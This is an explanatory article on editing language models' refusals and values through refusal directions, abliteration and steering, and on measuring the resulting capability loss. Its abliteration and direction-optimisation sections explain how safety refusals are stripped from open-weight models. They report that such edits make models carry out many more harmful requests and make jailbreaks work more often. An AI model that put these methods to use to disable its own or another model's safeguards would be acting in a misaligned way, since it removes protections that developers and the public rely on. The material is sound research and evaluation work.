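# Editing a language model's refusals or values without losing capability

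## What an edit to refusals or values changes

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The companies that build these models train them to decline some requests and to handle political and moral questions in a particular way. Other people often want a different balance, and sometimes the companies do too once a model is in use. Most of them can't afford to train a new model, so they edit the finished one to change what it refuses or which values its answers express, and hope everything else stays the same.

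Whether it does depends on where a model keeps its refusals and values, and on what else it keeps there.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that are set during training and then stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, and the model computes new activations for each text. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

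Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer share one running sum, the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Layer $\ell$ computes an update from the sum so far, $h_{\ell-1}$, and adds it to that sum. Within each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block adds the result of processing each token separately. The final activation is the token's starting values plus every layer's contribution, and the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. The same list of numbers therefore carries the information for both a refusal and a step of arithmetic.

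A model's refusals and values come from the same weights as its knowledge and skill. A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and then turns it into an assistant through post-training. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes the usual order of post-training, in which the developer trains the model on example answers, including refusals, and then on preferences between pairs of answers, either directly or through a separate reward model. Developers train values in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards its Claude models during training for answers that reflect chosen traits, and trains them to treat opposing political views with equal depth.

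Post-training does not create a separate part of the model for refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found factual knowledge in almost exactly the same places, while the internal pattern associated with refusal had changed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from post-trained models into their base versions to test which weights transferred refusal. On harmful requests, copying MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying attention weights. Earlier research also located much of a model's factual knowledge in MLP blocks.

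Some of the behaviour a user sees comes from filters outside the model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to distinguish behaviour in the weights from behaviour that external filters enforce. A company can change a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often after a change to the safeguards. People who download a model's weights don't get these filters, and the behaviour they want to change is in the weights.

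### Directions

To edit a behaviour inside the stream, one needs to know what it looks like there. The standard method is the difference in means. Run the model on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers, average the activations within each group, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}(\text{refused}) - \text{mean}(\text{answered})$$

The result is a vector from the typical answered prompt to the typical refused one. Dividing it by its length gives a unit direction, $\hat r$. In practice, researchers usually average harmful and harmless requests separately, assuming the model refuses the harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open chat models, one such direction largely controlled refusal.

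There are two basic things to do with a direction, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes them as follows for an activation $x$:

$$\text{removal: } x' = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + \alpha\,\hat r$$

The product $x\cdot\hat r$ measures how far the activation already points along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push.

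In a two-dimensional example, suppose refused prompts have an average activation of (4,2) and answered prompts (1,2). The difference is (3,0), so the unit direction is (1,0). An activation of (3,4) extends 3 units along that direction, so removing the direction subtracts (3,0) and leaves (0,4). Adding twice the direction to the original activation gives (5,4). The method is appealing because both edits leave the second number at 4, preserving whatever the model stores there.

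The example is an easy case because the two averages differed only in the first number. As *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) points out, a difference in means includes whatever separates the two groups of prompts, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the refused prompts were also more formal, and the second number tracked formality, the unit direction might be (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction from (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), so the second number falls from 4 to 1.12 although nobody meant to change it.

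Using too few prompts can also give misleading results. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) measured the cosine between a direction for politically sensitive topics and one for safety refusals. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In one model, the directions seemed nearly the same when Frank used eight pairs of safety prompts, with a cosine of 0.83, but the cosine fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

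### Who edits, and why

Developers want to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because of a single word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives the example of "shoot", which is harmless in "Where can I shoot a good photo?" but not in "How do I shoot someone?" The paper investigates whether false refusals come from the training answers, which typically combine a statement of refusal with a reason. Models trained on the reasons alone declined fewer harmless requests, with no consistent loss on six capability benchmarks or in resistance to four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

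Developers also want the reverse edit, which makes a model refuse harmful requests that it still answers. This matters most before they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and developers can't correct those copies afterwards. Firms that deploy a model for a narrow purpose may want it to avoid a subject entirely. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used one method both to remove refusals on political topics and to add them. When this edit fails, the model usually refuses too much. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, left this edit out of their benchmark, partly because pushing a model along its refusal direction tends to make it refuse everything.

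Removing refusal altogether is mostly done by people other than the model's original developer. In a survey of public repositories, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately weakened or removed between January 2024 and March 2026. At least 1,055 publishers made them, and 61% of those publishers released only one. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as open to good or bad use. General chatbots were the largest group, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%. Young lists reasons researchers want such models, including security testing and simulations of human behaviour that a refusing model would spoil. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people can modify downloaded weights without the developer's oversight or control.

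Those who edit a model's political and moral answers are a different group, often companies that want to use the model outside the political system it came from. García-Ferrero and colleagues at one such company, Multiverse Computing, edited Chinese models to discuss subjects the Chinese government restricts. The AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 for the same purpose, and its page for the resulting model, *R1 1776*, reports mathematics and reasoning scores on par with the original. Developers also adjust their own models, and customers can press them to do so. Fortune (2025) describes a US executive order of July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

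Changing a model's political answers can take more than removing its refusals. Frank asked successive Qwen models sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of them. The later Qwen3.5 models refused none, but their answers got the highest possible score for following the party line. Since Qwen3.5 has no refusals to remove on these questions, an edit would have to change the answers themselves.

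It is also hard to change one political opinion without changing others. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a New York Times analysis of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Over several months, Grok's answers moved right on economic questions and left on social ones. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters recreated these shifts by swapping xAI's system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. xAI may not have changed the weights, so this may not have been an edit to the model itself, but anyone who edits values in the weights would probably face the same difficulty.

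### Careful edits and crude ones

Any of these edits can be crude or careful. A crude edit just computes the direction and removes it, while a careful one includes a step designed to spare unrelated behaviour. Siu and colleagues, for instance, discarded any setting that changed the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a fixed limit. Other researchers restrict which directions the edit can change, apply it only to certain prompts, or train the model further afterwards to repair the damage.

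The claim under test is that a careful edit damages a model's capabilities less than a crude edit with the same effect. The effects have to match for the comparison to be fair. An edit that removes half of a model's refusals will usually do less damage than one that removes them all simply because it is a smaller change, even if it was made with no more care.

Editing a model's refusals or values can cause capability loss, meaning lower scores for knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following. It can also cause entanglement, meaning an unintended change in another behaviour. Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" in this sense. They found that removing refusal often worsened a model's judgement of everyday moral questions, by as much as 26%, which a test of capability alone would have missed.

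Geometry gives a reason to expect the claim to hold. If the directions for refusal and arithmetic are perpendicular, removing one leaves the other unchanged, just as setting a vector's first coordinate to zero leaves its second coordinate alone. Damage then occurs when the directions are not perpendicular, and a careful editor can reduce that overlap. There is plenty of room for separate directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Learned directions are not random, but some are nearly perpendicular. Frank compared the political and safety directions in five models and found a cosine close to zero in four of them. Experiments on the weights also offer some support. *Localizing Safety Alignment* got a better balance of safety and usefulness by copying a selected subset of MLP blocks than by copying all of them.

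Frank also removed the political direction and read the answers. Across three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and invented ones fell from 5 to 4. This is decent evidence that the removal did no harm, but weaker evidence that it achieved much, since evasive answers only fell from 6 to 4.

A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing, but 72% of its answers were fabrications of some kind, such as putting Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that in this model the censorship direction also carries the facts about the censored events. That may be right, but the edits were 2 to 20 times as strong as plain removal. At 8 times, the activation (3,4) becomes (−21,4), which is far from anything the model produces by itself, so overshooting could explain some of the fabrication. However, edits to the safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events, which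 is evidence against that explanation.

Refusal may never be fully separable from capability. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) argues that a model must recognise harm to refuse a harmful request, and that recognising what a request means is part of being useful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that served safety alone and found none. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusing a dangerous question and declining a question for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction. What the study extracted from safety refusals carried over to admissions of ignorance more readily than the reverse, so an edit aimed at safety refusals could plausibly make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know.

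Editing refusals can also have side effects on tasks that the model never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave models a decision task in which the unedited versions did not refuse in any of 10,800 decisions. Deleting the refusal direction from the weights still changed how they decided, making a Gemma model less confident and a Qwen model more confident.

How much two behaviours overlap depends partly on the prompts used to measure them. In GLM-4-9B, the one model where Frank found the political and safety directions close together, the cosine at an early layer was 0.93 when the political prompts covered a few narrow topics. With a broader set of political prompts, it was 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The editor chooses the prompts, so at least some of the entanglement is within the editor's control.

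## How to measure what an edit costs

The capability an edit removes is the difference between a measurement of the original model and one of the edited model. Both measurements are noisy, and a researcher can easily make a damaging edit look harmless, or a weak one look precise, unintentionally. It helps to measure the original model first, then how much of the intended change the edit achieved, then the edited model's capability. Comparing edits is worthwhile only after these steps, at settings where the edits achieve the same change. Prompts, scoring and numerical precision should stay the same throughout.

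### The original model

Published scores make a poor baseline, because whoever published them probably used different prompts or software. Rerunning the unedited model also shows how much results vary without any edit. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. They repeated the run with the same command, with different software, on a single processor and on older hardware. Each time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong although the weights were identical, because rounding errors add up differently on each setup. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points.

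The precision of the weights matters more. People often store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 so that a model fits on a cheaper machine, and in the same experiments this alone lowered the 8B model's score by 1.7 points. Anyone who compares a 16-bit original with a 4-bit edited copy will mistake that loss for an effect of the edit. A 4-bit copy of a 70B model lost 39 points, apparently in large part because of a bug in the software that ran it.

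Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes the repeat run a formal step called the null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should show zero difference. Kaplan also shows why the reasoning setting must be held constant. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, so it is safest to test an edited model with reasoning on and off.

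### The intended change

Researchers usually count refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Young's list of phrases included the words "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that complied but added a warning could count as a refusal. Young therefore treats the rates as rough proxies.

When a phrase list is used to detect refusals, missed refusals are often a bigger problem than false flags. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a phrase list against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o as a judge. When the list did flag an answer, it was right 93% of the time. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found a similar rate, with 63 of 67 flagged answers being refusals. In the four errors, the phrase came in the middle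 of a real answer. All 54 answers that opened with a listed phrase were refusals.

A stock phrase at the start of an answer is good evidence of refusal, but its absence is weak evidence that the model complied. An edit could remove the stock opening and leave the model just as evasive, and phrase matching would count that as a complete success. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for measuring false refusals, arguing that earlier work validated it against human labels and that it is easier to reproduce than a proprietary judge. But for a base model, which had never learned the stock wording, the paper reports a false refusal rate of 0.4% with phrase matching and 3.2% with a safety classifier.

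Model judges can be inconsistent too. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) used one model to label 4.2 million training examples five times each. Of the answers marked noncompliant in any single pass, more than half did not get that label in all five. On the same data, 81% of the answers flagged by a widely used phrase list were compliant, and 94% of all noncompliant answers contained no listed phrase. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for safety refusals, because the paper's definition of noncompliance includes saying that a question has no answer. A judge needs written rules and a sample of human labels to check it against. One useful rule, from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), is to count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance.

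### Capability, and what else should stay the same

Four tests recur in the editing literature.

| Test | What the model has to do | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | Long answers can get worse, since one letter is enough |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | Harder mathematics and other kinds of reasoning |
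| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a length or format | An answer can obey the instruction and still be wrong or useless |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions to which a popular answer is false | Errors outside well-known misconceptions |

Some of these scores can also be misleading. Strict matching on GSM8K can make a change in answer format look like a loss of arithmetic ability. The wrong options in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version often overlap, so a model can sometimes find the right one by picking the odd one out.

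MMLU and GSM8K no longer separate the strongest models, which by 2024 already scored close to 90% on MMLU and above 95% on GSM8K. This matters less for measuring an edit than for ranking models, because the edited model is compared with its original. But a test that is too easy can still miss slight damage, which rarely changes answers the model gave with high confidence. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its choice of words. The result never changed on 5,604 of the questions. Dropping these nearly halved the test and kept most of the questions on which damaged copies differed from the original.

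Their full set of tests also included GPQA (expert-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (tasks chosen because earlier models did badly at them) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories). Llama-3.1-8B scored 42% on the whole set, which leaves plenty of room to measure a fall in the small open models that most editing studies use. The leading models scored around 90% on GPQA and MMLU-Pro by the end of 2025, so someone editing a very strong open model will need harder tests, such as long programming tasks.

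Entanglement, where an edit also changes other behaviours, needs separate tests, especially of behaviours close to the one the editor meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce false refusals. Fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K held up, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. But jailbreaks worked substantially more often, which tests using only ordinary harmful prompts would have missed. This happened even when the steering method included a step to preserve refusals.

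Reporting each behaviour separately also helps. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of misalignment, and the overall score didn't change even though self-interest and acceptance of oversight clearly shifted.

### How small a loss a test can show

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error as

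$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. At 70% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems this is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1319}\approx0.0126$, or about 1.3 points. If we treat the two models' scores as separate estimates, their errors combine and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.8 points. A one-point loss is invisible at that resolution. Even two identical scores would be compatible with a real loss of three points, which is worth remembering when a paper reports "no significant change".

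But both models answered the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Comparing the answers item by item takes out that shared variation. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, does this with a table of four counts. Here is an invented example for GSM8K:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Original right** | 903 | 20 |
| **Original wrong** | 7 | 389 |

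The original model solved 923 problems and the edited model 910, a loss of one percentage point. The test ignores the 1,292 problems on which the two models agree, because they don't help to show which is better. Of the other 27, 20 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. If the edit did no harm, each change was equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 20 or more going from right to wrong would be about 1%, so the loss is probably real.

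Even with pairing, a small loss can be hard to distinguish from chance. If the edit had broken 73 answers and fixed 60, the net loss would still be 13 problems, but chance alone would produce a net loss at least that large about 15% of the time. When an edit changes many answers in both directions, the test needs more questions. By pooling 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of 0.3 points in a 70B model.

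Pooling can hide a loss confined to one subject, though. One of their compressed 8B models lost only 0.11 points overall, well within the noise, yet a test of its worst benchmark alone found a significant drop. Anyone editing refusals should probably run both kinds of test, since Young found that removing refusals damaged arithmetic most.

Coding tests are often small. HumanEval has 164 problems, which gives a standard error of 4 points at 50% accuracy. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging several answers to each problem and then comparing the original and edited models problem by problem can reduce this to 1 or 2 points.

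### KL divergence

Editors also use a measure that needs no correct answers. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. With $P$ for the original and $Q$ for the edited model,

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' output probabilities is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Editors usually average it over a set of harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues, following Arditi and colleagues, discarded settings where it exceeded 0.1, and Young describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation.

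A good deal can change below that limit. Suppose the original gives the true answer a probability of 0.55 and a single false rival 0.45, and the edit swaps them. Then

$$D_{KL}=0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx0.02$$

The model now gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, yet the KL divergence is only a fifth of the permitted 0.1. The true answer's probability would have to drop to about 0.33 before KL reached that limit. Averaging makes the screen more lenient still, because the average can stay low when one prompt in ten is badly affected and the other nine are unaffected. KL also covers only the text on which it is measured. Young used the first token of the answer to each of 100 harmless prompts, which is little guide to what happens later in an answer or on harder questions. Arditi and colleagues still saw TruthfulQA scores fall after screening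 their edits with KL.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting changed answers alongside accuracy, and found that KL correlates well with that count. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how KL relates to changes in a model's first-choice token, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of tokens on which the first choice changes grows roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the changes. At a KL of 0.1, Felicio's results imply that the first choice changes on about 4% to 18% of tokens, depending on the model and the text. Comparing KL figures from two papers that used different prompts is therefore risky.

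Felicio recommends total variation for such comparisons. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.10 in the example above. It matches the share of changed tokens almost one for one.

Neither number measures harm. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B (set some of its weights to zero) by two methods that each produced a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. These were compression methods, and Felicio warns that the relationship between KL and accuracy may not hold for fine-tuned models. I see no reason to expect KL to predict harm better in refusal edits, so it seems best used to discard bad settings quickly before testing the rest properly.

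### Comparing edits at equal effect

Most edits have a dial, such as the steering strength $\alpha$ or the fraction of a direction that the editor removes. The table gives invented results for two edits meant to reduce false refusals, as the editor turns the dial up:

| False refusals removed | GSM8K points lost, crude edit | GSM8K points lost, careful edit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
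| 75% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 6.0 | 5.7 |

Comparing edits at different strengths can exaggerate the difference in their precision. Suppose a paper reports that the crude edit loses 6.0 points at full strength, while the careful one loses 0.8 at a gentle setting that removes half of the false refusals. If the crude edit is turned down until it also removes half, it loses 0.9 points, so nearly all of the reported gap came from the difference in strength.

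Comparing editing methods at a single strength can mislead. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), no method had a measurable effect on an 8B Llama model at the weakest setting tried, so a comparison there could not have distinguished them. On a 3B model, plain steering raised the target value and the unintended ones roughly in proportion. A version that corrected for overlap between values raised the target without a proportional rise in the others, as expected from a real gain in precision. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested only one strength and lists this as a limitation, because a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy.

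*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and, for each one with an adjustable strength, plotted side effects against the intended effect. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects, so a prompt belongs in the comparison whenever it can produce the same change.

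Researchers can also hold performance on other tasks equal and compare how much of the intended change each method achieves, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did in *Steer2Edit*. Either approach is fair as long as researchers choose the edit's strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise the chosen setting will look better than it is, a bias that Yang and colleagues acknowledge in part of their study.

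## Removing a refusal direction from the weights

Abliteration permanently removes the refusal direction by editing the model's weights. Subtracting the direction from the activations requires an intervention at every layer each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights once has exactly the same effect. The edit needs no further training or examples of harmful answers, and it can be written as a single equation, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

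### How the equation works

In each layer, attention and the MLP block both end by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix, $W$, and adding the result to the residual stream. Young gives the edit to such a matrix as

$$W' = W - \alpha\, r r^{T} W$$

Here $r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of it that the editor removes. Arditi and colleagues remove all of it, so $\alpha = 1$.

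Suppose the matrix receives a vector $u$. Its output is $Wu$, and $r^{T}Wu$ measures how far that output points along the refusal direction. For the edited matrix, the same measurement gives

$$r^{T}W'u = r^{T}Wu - \alpha\,(r^{T}r)\,(r^{T}Wu) = (1-\alpha)\,r^{T}Wu$$

because $r^{T}r = 1$ for a vector of length 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the result is zero for every possible $u$, so no prompt can make the matrix write along $r$. The rest of the output stays as it was. For any direction $v$ perpendicular to $r$, the product $v^{T}r$ is zero and the subtracted term disappears.

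A two-dimensional case shows the edit at work. Take $r = (1,0)$ and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix maps the input (1,1) to (3,4), and the edited matrix maps it to (0,4). In the earlier example, removing the direction from the activation (3,4) also gave (0,4).

If the editor removes $r$ from each token's starting values and from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, no term in the stream's running sum has a component along $r$, so the total has none either. The weight edit therefore has the same effect as removing $r$ from the stream at every layer, and measurements of one apply to the other.

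The guarantee fails in models that rescale a block's output after the multiplication, because stretching each number by a different amount can tilt the output back towards $r$. Google's recent Gemma models and the open OLMo models do this, according to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

Even where the algebra is exact, the edit affects harmless prompts. In the earlier example, the prompts the model answered had an average activation of (1,2), so their average value along the refusal direction was 1. Abliteration sets this value to 0 on every prompt, so the model loses anything else it used the value for, along with the refusals.

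### The original measurements

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made them answer most of the time. The effect sometimes depended on the system prompt. On another 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80% without a system prompt, but only 23% with its default one, which contains safety guidance. Qwen 7B complied with 75% without a system prompt and 79% with its default one. An editor who tests a model without the system prompt it will be deployed with can therefore misjudge how much refusal is left.

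The capability results were good. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family (ARC is a set of school science questions):

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

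Scores in the first three columns rise about as often as they fall. TruthfulQA scores fall every time, by an average of 2.1 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects on which a model is already close to refusing.

The results don't rule out small losses elsewhere. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the edited models scored within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores, but the interval for GSM8K extends two to three points either way. Arditi and colleagues also ran these benchmarks without the chat format, following the practice of a public leaderboard, so the prompts differed somewhat from those in ordinary use.

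"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" leaves open what the direction represents. The paper calls it a refusal direction because of what it does, and says it could instead represent something like "harm" or "danger". If so, removing it could impair more than refusal, because a model probably also uses a representation of harm for other things, such as moral judgement or recognising abuse. Removing a direction that only controlled refusal would leave those abilities intact.

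### Later tests

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, repeated much of the experiment on two newer small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K scores rose by 0.9 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama, and IFEval scores rose by 0.6 on both. Scores on HumanEval, the small coding test, fell by 0.6 points (one problem) on Qwen and 1.8 points (three problems) on Llama. TruthfulQA scores fell again, by 2.7 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama.

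Kabir and Tiganj's other tests suggest that the edit does affect judgements about harm. On ToxiGen, which asks a model to recognise hateful statements about minority groups, Qwen dropped from 83.4% to 68.4%, while Llama lost only 1.9 points. Both models lost about 4 points on everyday moral questions. Qwen also became more willing to describe things that don't exist, accepting 76% of questions about invented entities, up from 61%, while Llama's rate fell slightly. Kabir and Tiganj edited and tested each model once, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the 15-point fall on ToxiGen almost certainly isn't. Fafuła's decision task supports the same conclusion, since both edited models became more optimistic and a loss of instruction following didn't explain the change.

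Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. Models sometimes refuse these requests or add a warning to their output. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test of 5,200 such requests and abliterated Llama-3.3-70B to see whether that would help.

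False refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. Translation quality, as scored by three model judges, fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The edited model also seemed to omit or soften explicit details in fewer summaries (3.7%, down from 12.3%), though judges agree only moderately on what counts as softening. This is a real gain for a court, which needs summaries that include what the defendant did.

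General capability barely changed, with MMLU down 0.7 points and IFEval up 0.5, but TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points, more than in any of the models above. The court needed a model that would translate descriptions of crimes, but the edit also raised the share of plainly harmful requests that the model carried out from 14.5% to 55.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that a one-sentence system prompt naming the court halved the refusal rate on a sample of the requests, so such a prompt would be the obvious thing to try first.

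### Three refinements

The equation removes whatever direction the editor supplies, even one that mixes refusal with something useful. Most refinements therefore change how $r$ is chosen.

Arditi and colleagues screen many candidate directions before choosing one. They compute a difference in means at every layer and at several token positions, then test each resulting direction on held-out prompts. A good candidate stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. To protect capability, it must also leave the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. But if those prompts are everyday requests for recipes and emails, a direction that damages answers about conspiracy theories can pass.

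Projection deals with the problem that removal moves harmless prompts too. The editor takes the average activation on harmless prompts, $h$, and subtracts from the refusal direction whatever part of it lies along $h$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \frac{r\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

The new direction is perpendicular to $h$, so removing it leaves the average harmless activation unchanged. In the running example, $r$ is (1,0) and $h$ is (1,2). The formula gives (0.8, −0.4), or (0.89, −0.45) after rescaling to length 1. Removing $r$ moved the harmless average from (1,2) to (0,2), but removing the new direction leaves it at (1,2). The refused average moves from (4,2) to (1.6,3.2), which points in the same direction as the harmless average. But the activations of individual harmless prompts still move if they differ from the harmless average along the new direction.

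Subtracting too much can also leave a direction that is useless for editing. Young cites a study in which the direction computed by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics no longer controlled refusal.

Each row of a weight matrix produces one number of the output, and the row's length (its norm) affects how large that number tends to be. Removing a direction changes these lengths. If $r$ is (0.8,0.6) in the two-dimensional example, the rows shrink from lengths of 2.2 and 3.2 to 1.1 and 1.5, which weakens the whole output as well as changing its direction. In a real model the change to each row is far smaller, but it happens at every layer. Norm preservation edits only the direction of each row and then restores its original length. Because some rows need more stretching than others, this can bring back a little of the component just removed.

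All three make sense in theory, but there is little evidence for projection and norm preservation. As Young notes, most of it comes from blog posts, and the research papers cover models of at most 14 billion parameters.

### A better direction, and a cone of them

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps towards three goals, which are close to the screen's conditions. Removing the direction should make the model answer, adding it should make the model refuse, and removing it should leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. This method can reach directions that no difference in means would produce, whereas a screen can only pick the best candidate from a fixed list.

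On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as removing the plain difference in means. Removing the plain direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, or 5.6 on average, while removing the optimised one lowered them by 3.1 on average. The optimised direction did better on all seven models, though by only 0.3 points on Qwen2.5-3B. This is the best evidence that choosing a direction carefully reduces the damage, because the two edits had similar effects on refusal and the method hadn't been optimised for TruthfulQA.

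It is also good evidence that some loss is hard to avoid. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 15 comparisons that used a plain or screened direction, counting the models in the table above, those of Kabir and Tiganj, the court's Llama and these seven. They also fell on all seven models with the optimised direction. A fall of two or three points on one model could be chance, but a fall in every comparison is very unlikely to be.

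The same paper questions whether there is a single refusal direction at all. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal, leaving out the case where every $\lambda$ is zero. Such a set is a cone. In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1)$, it is the quarter of the plane in which neither number is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions. The difference in means is then one usable direction among infinitely many, and there is no particular reason for it to be the one with the fewest side effects.

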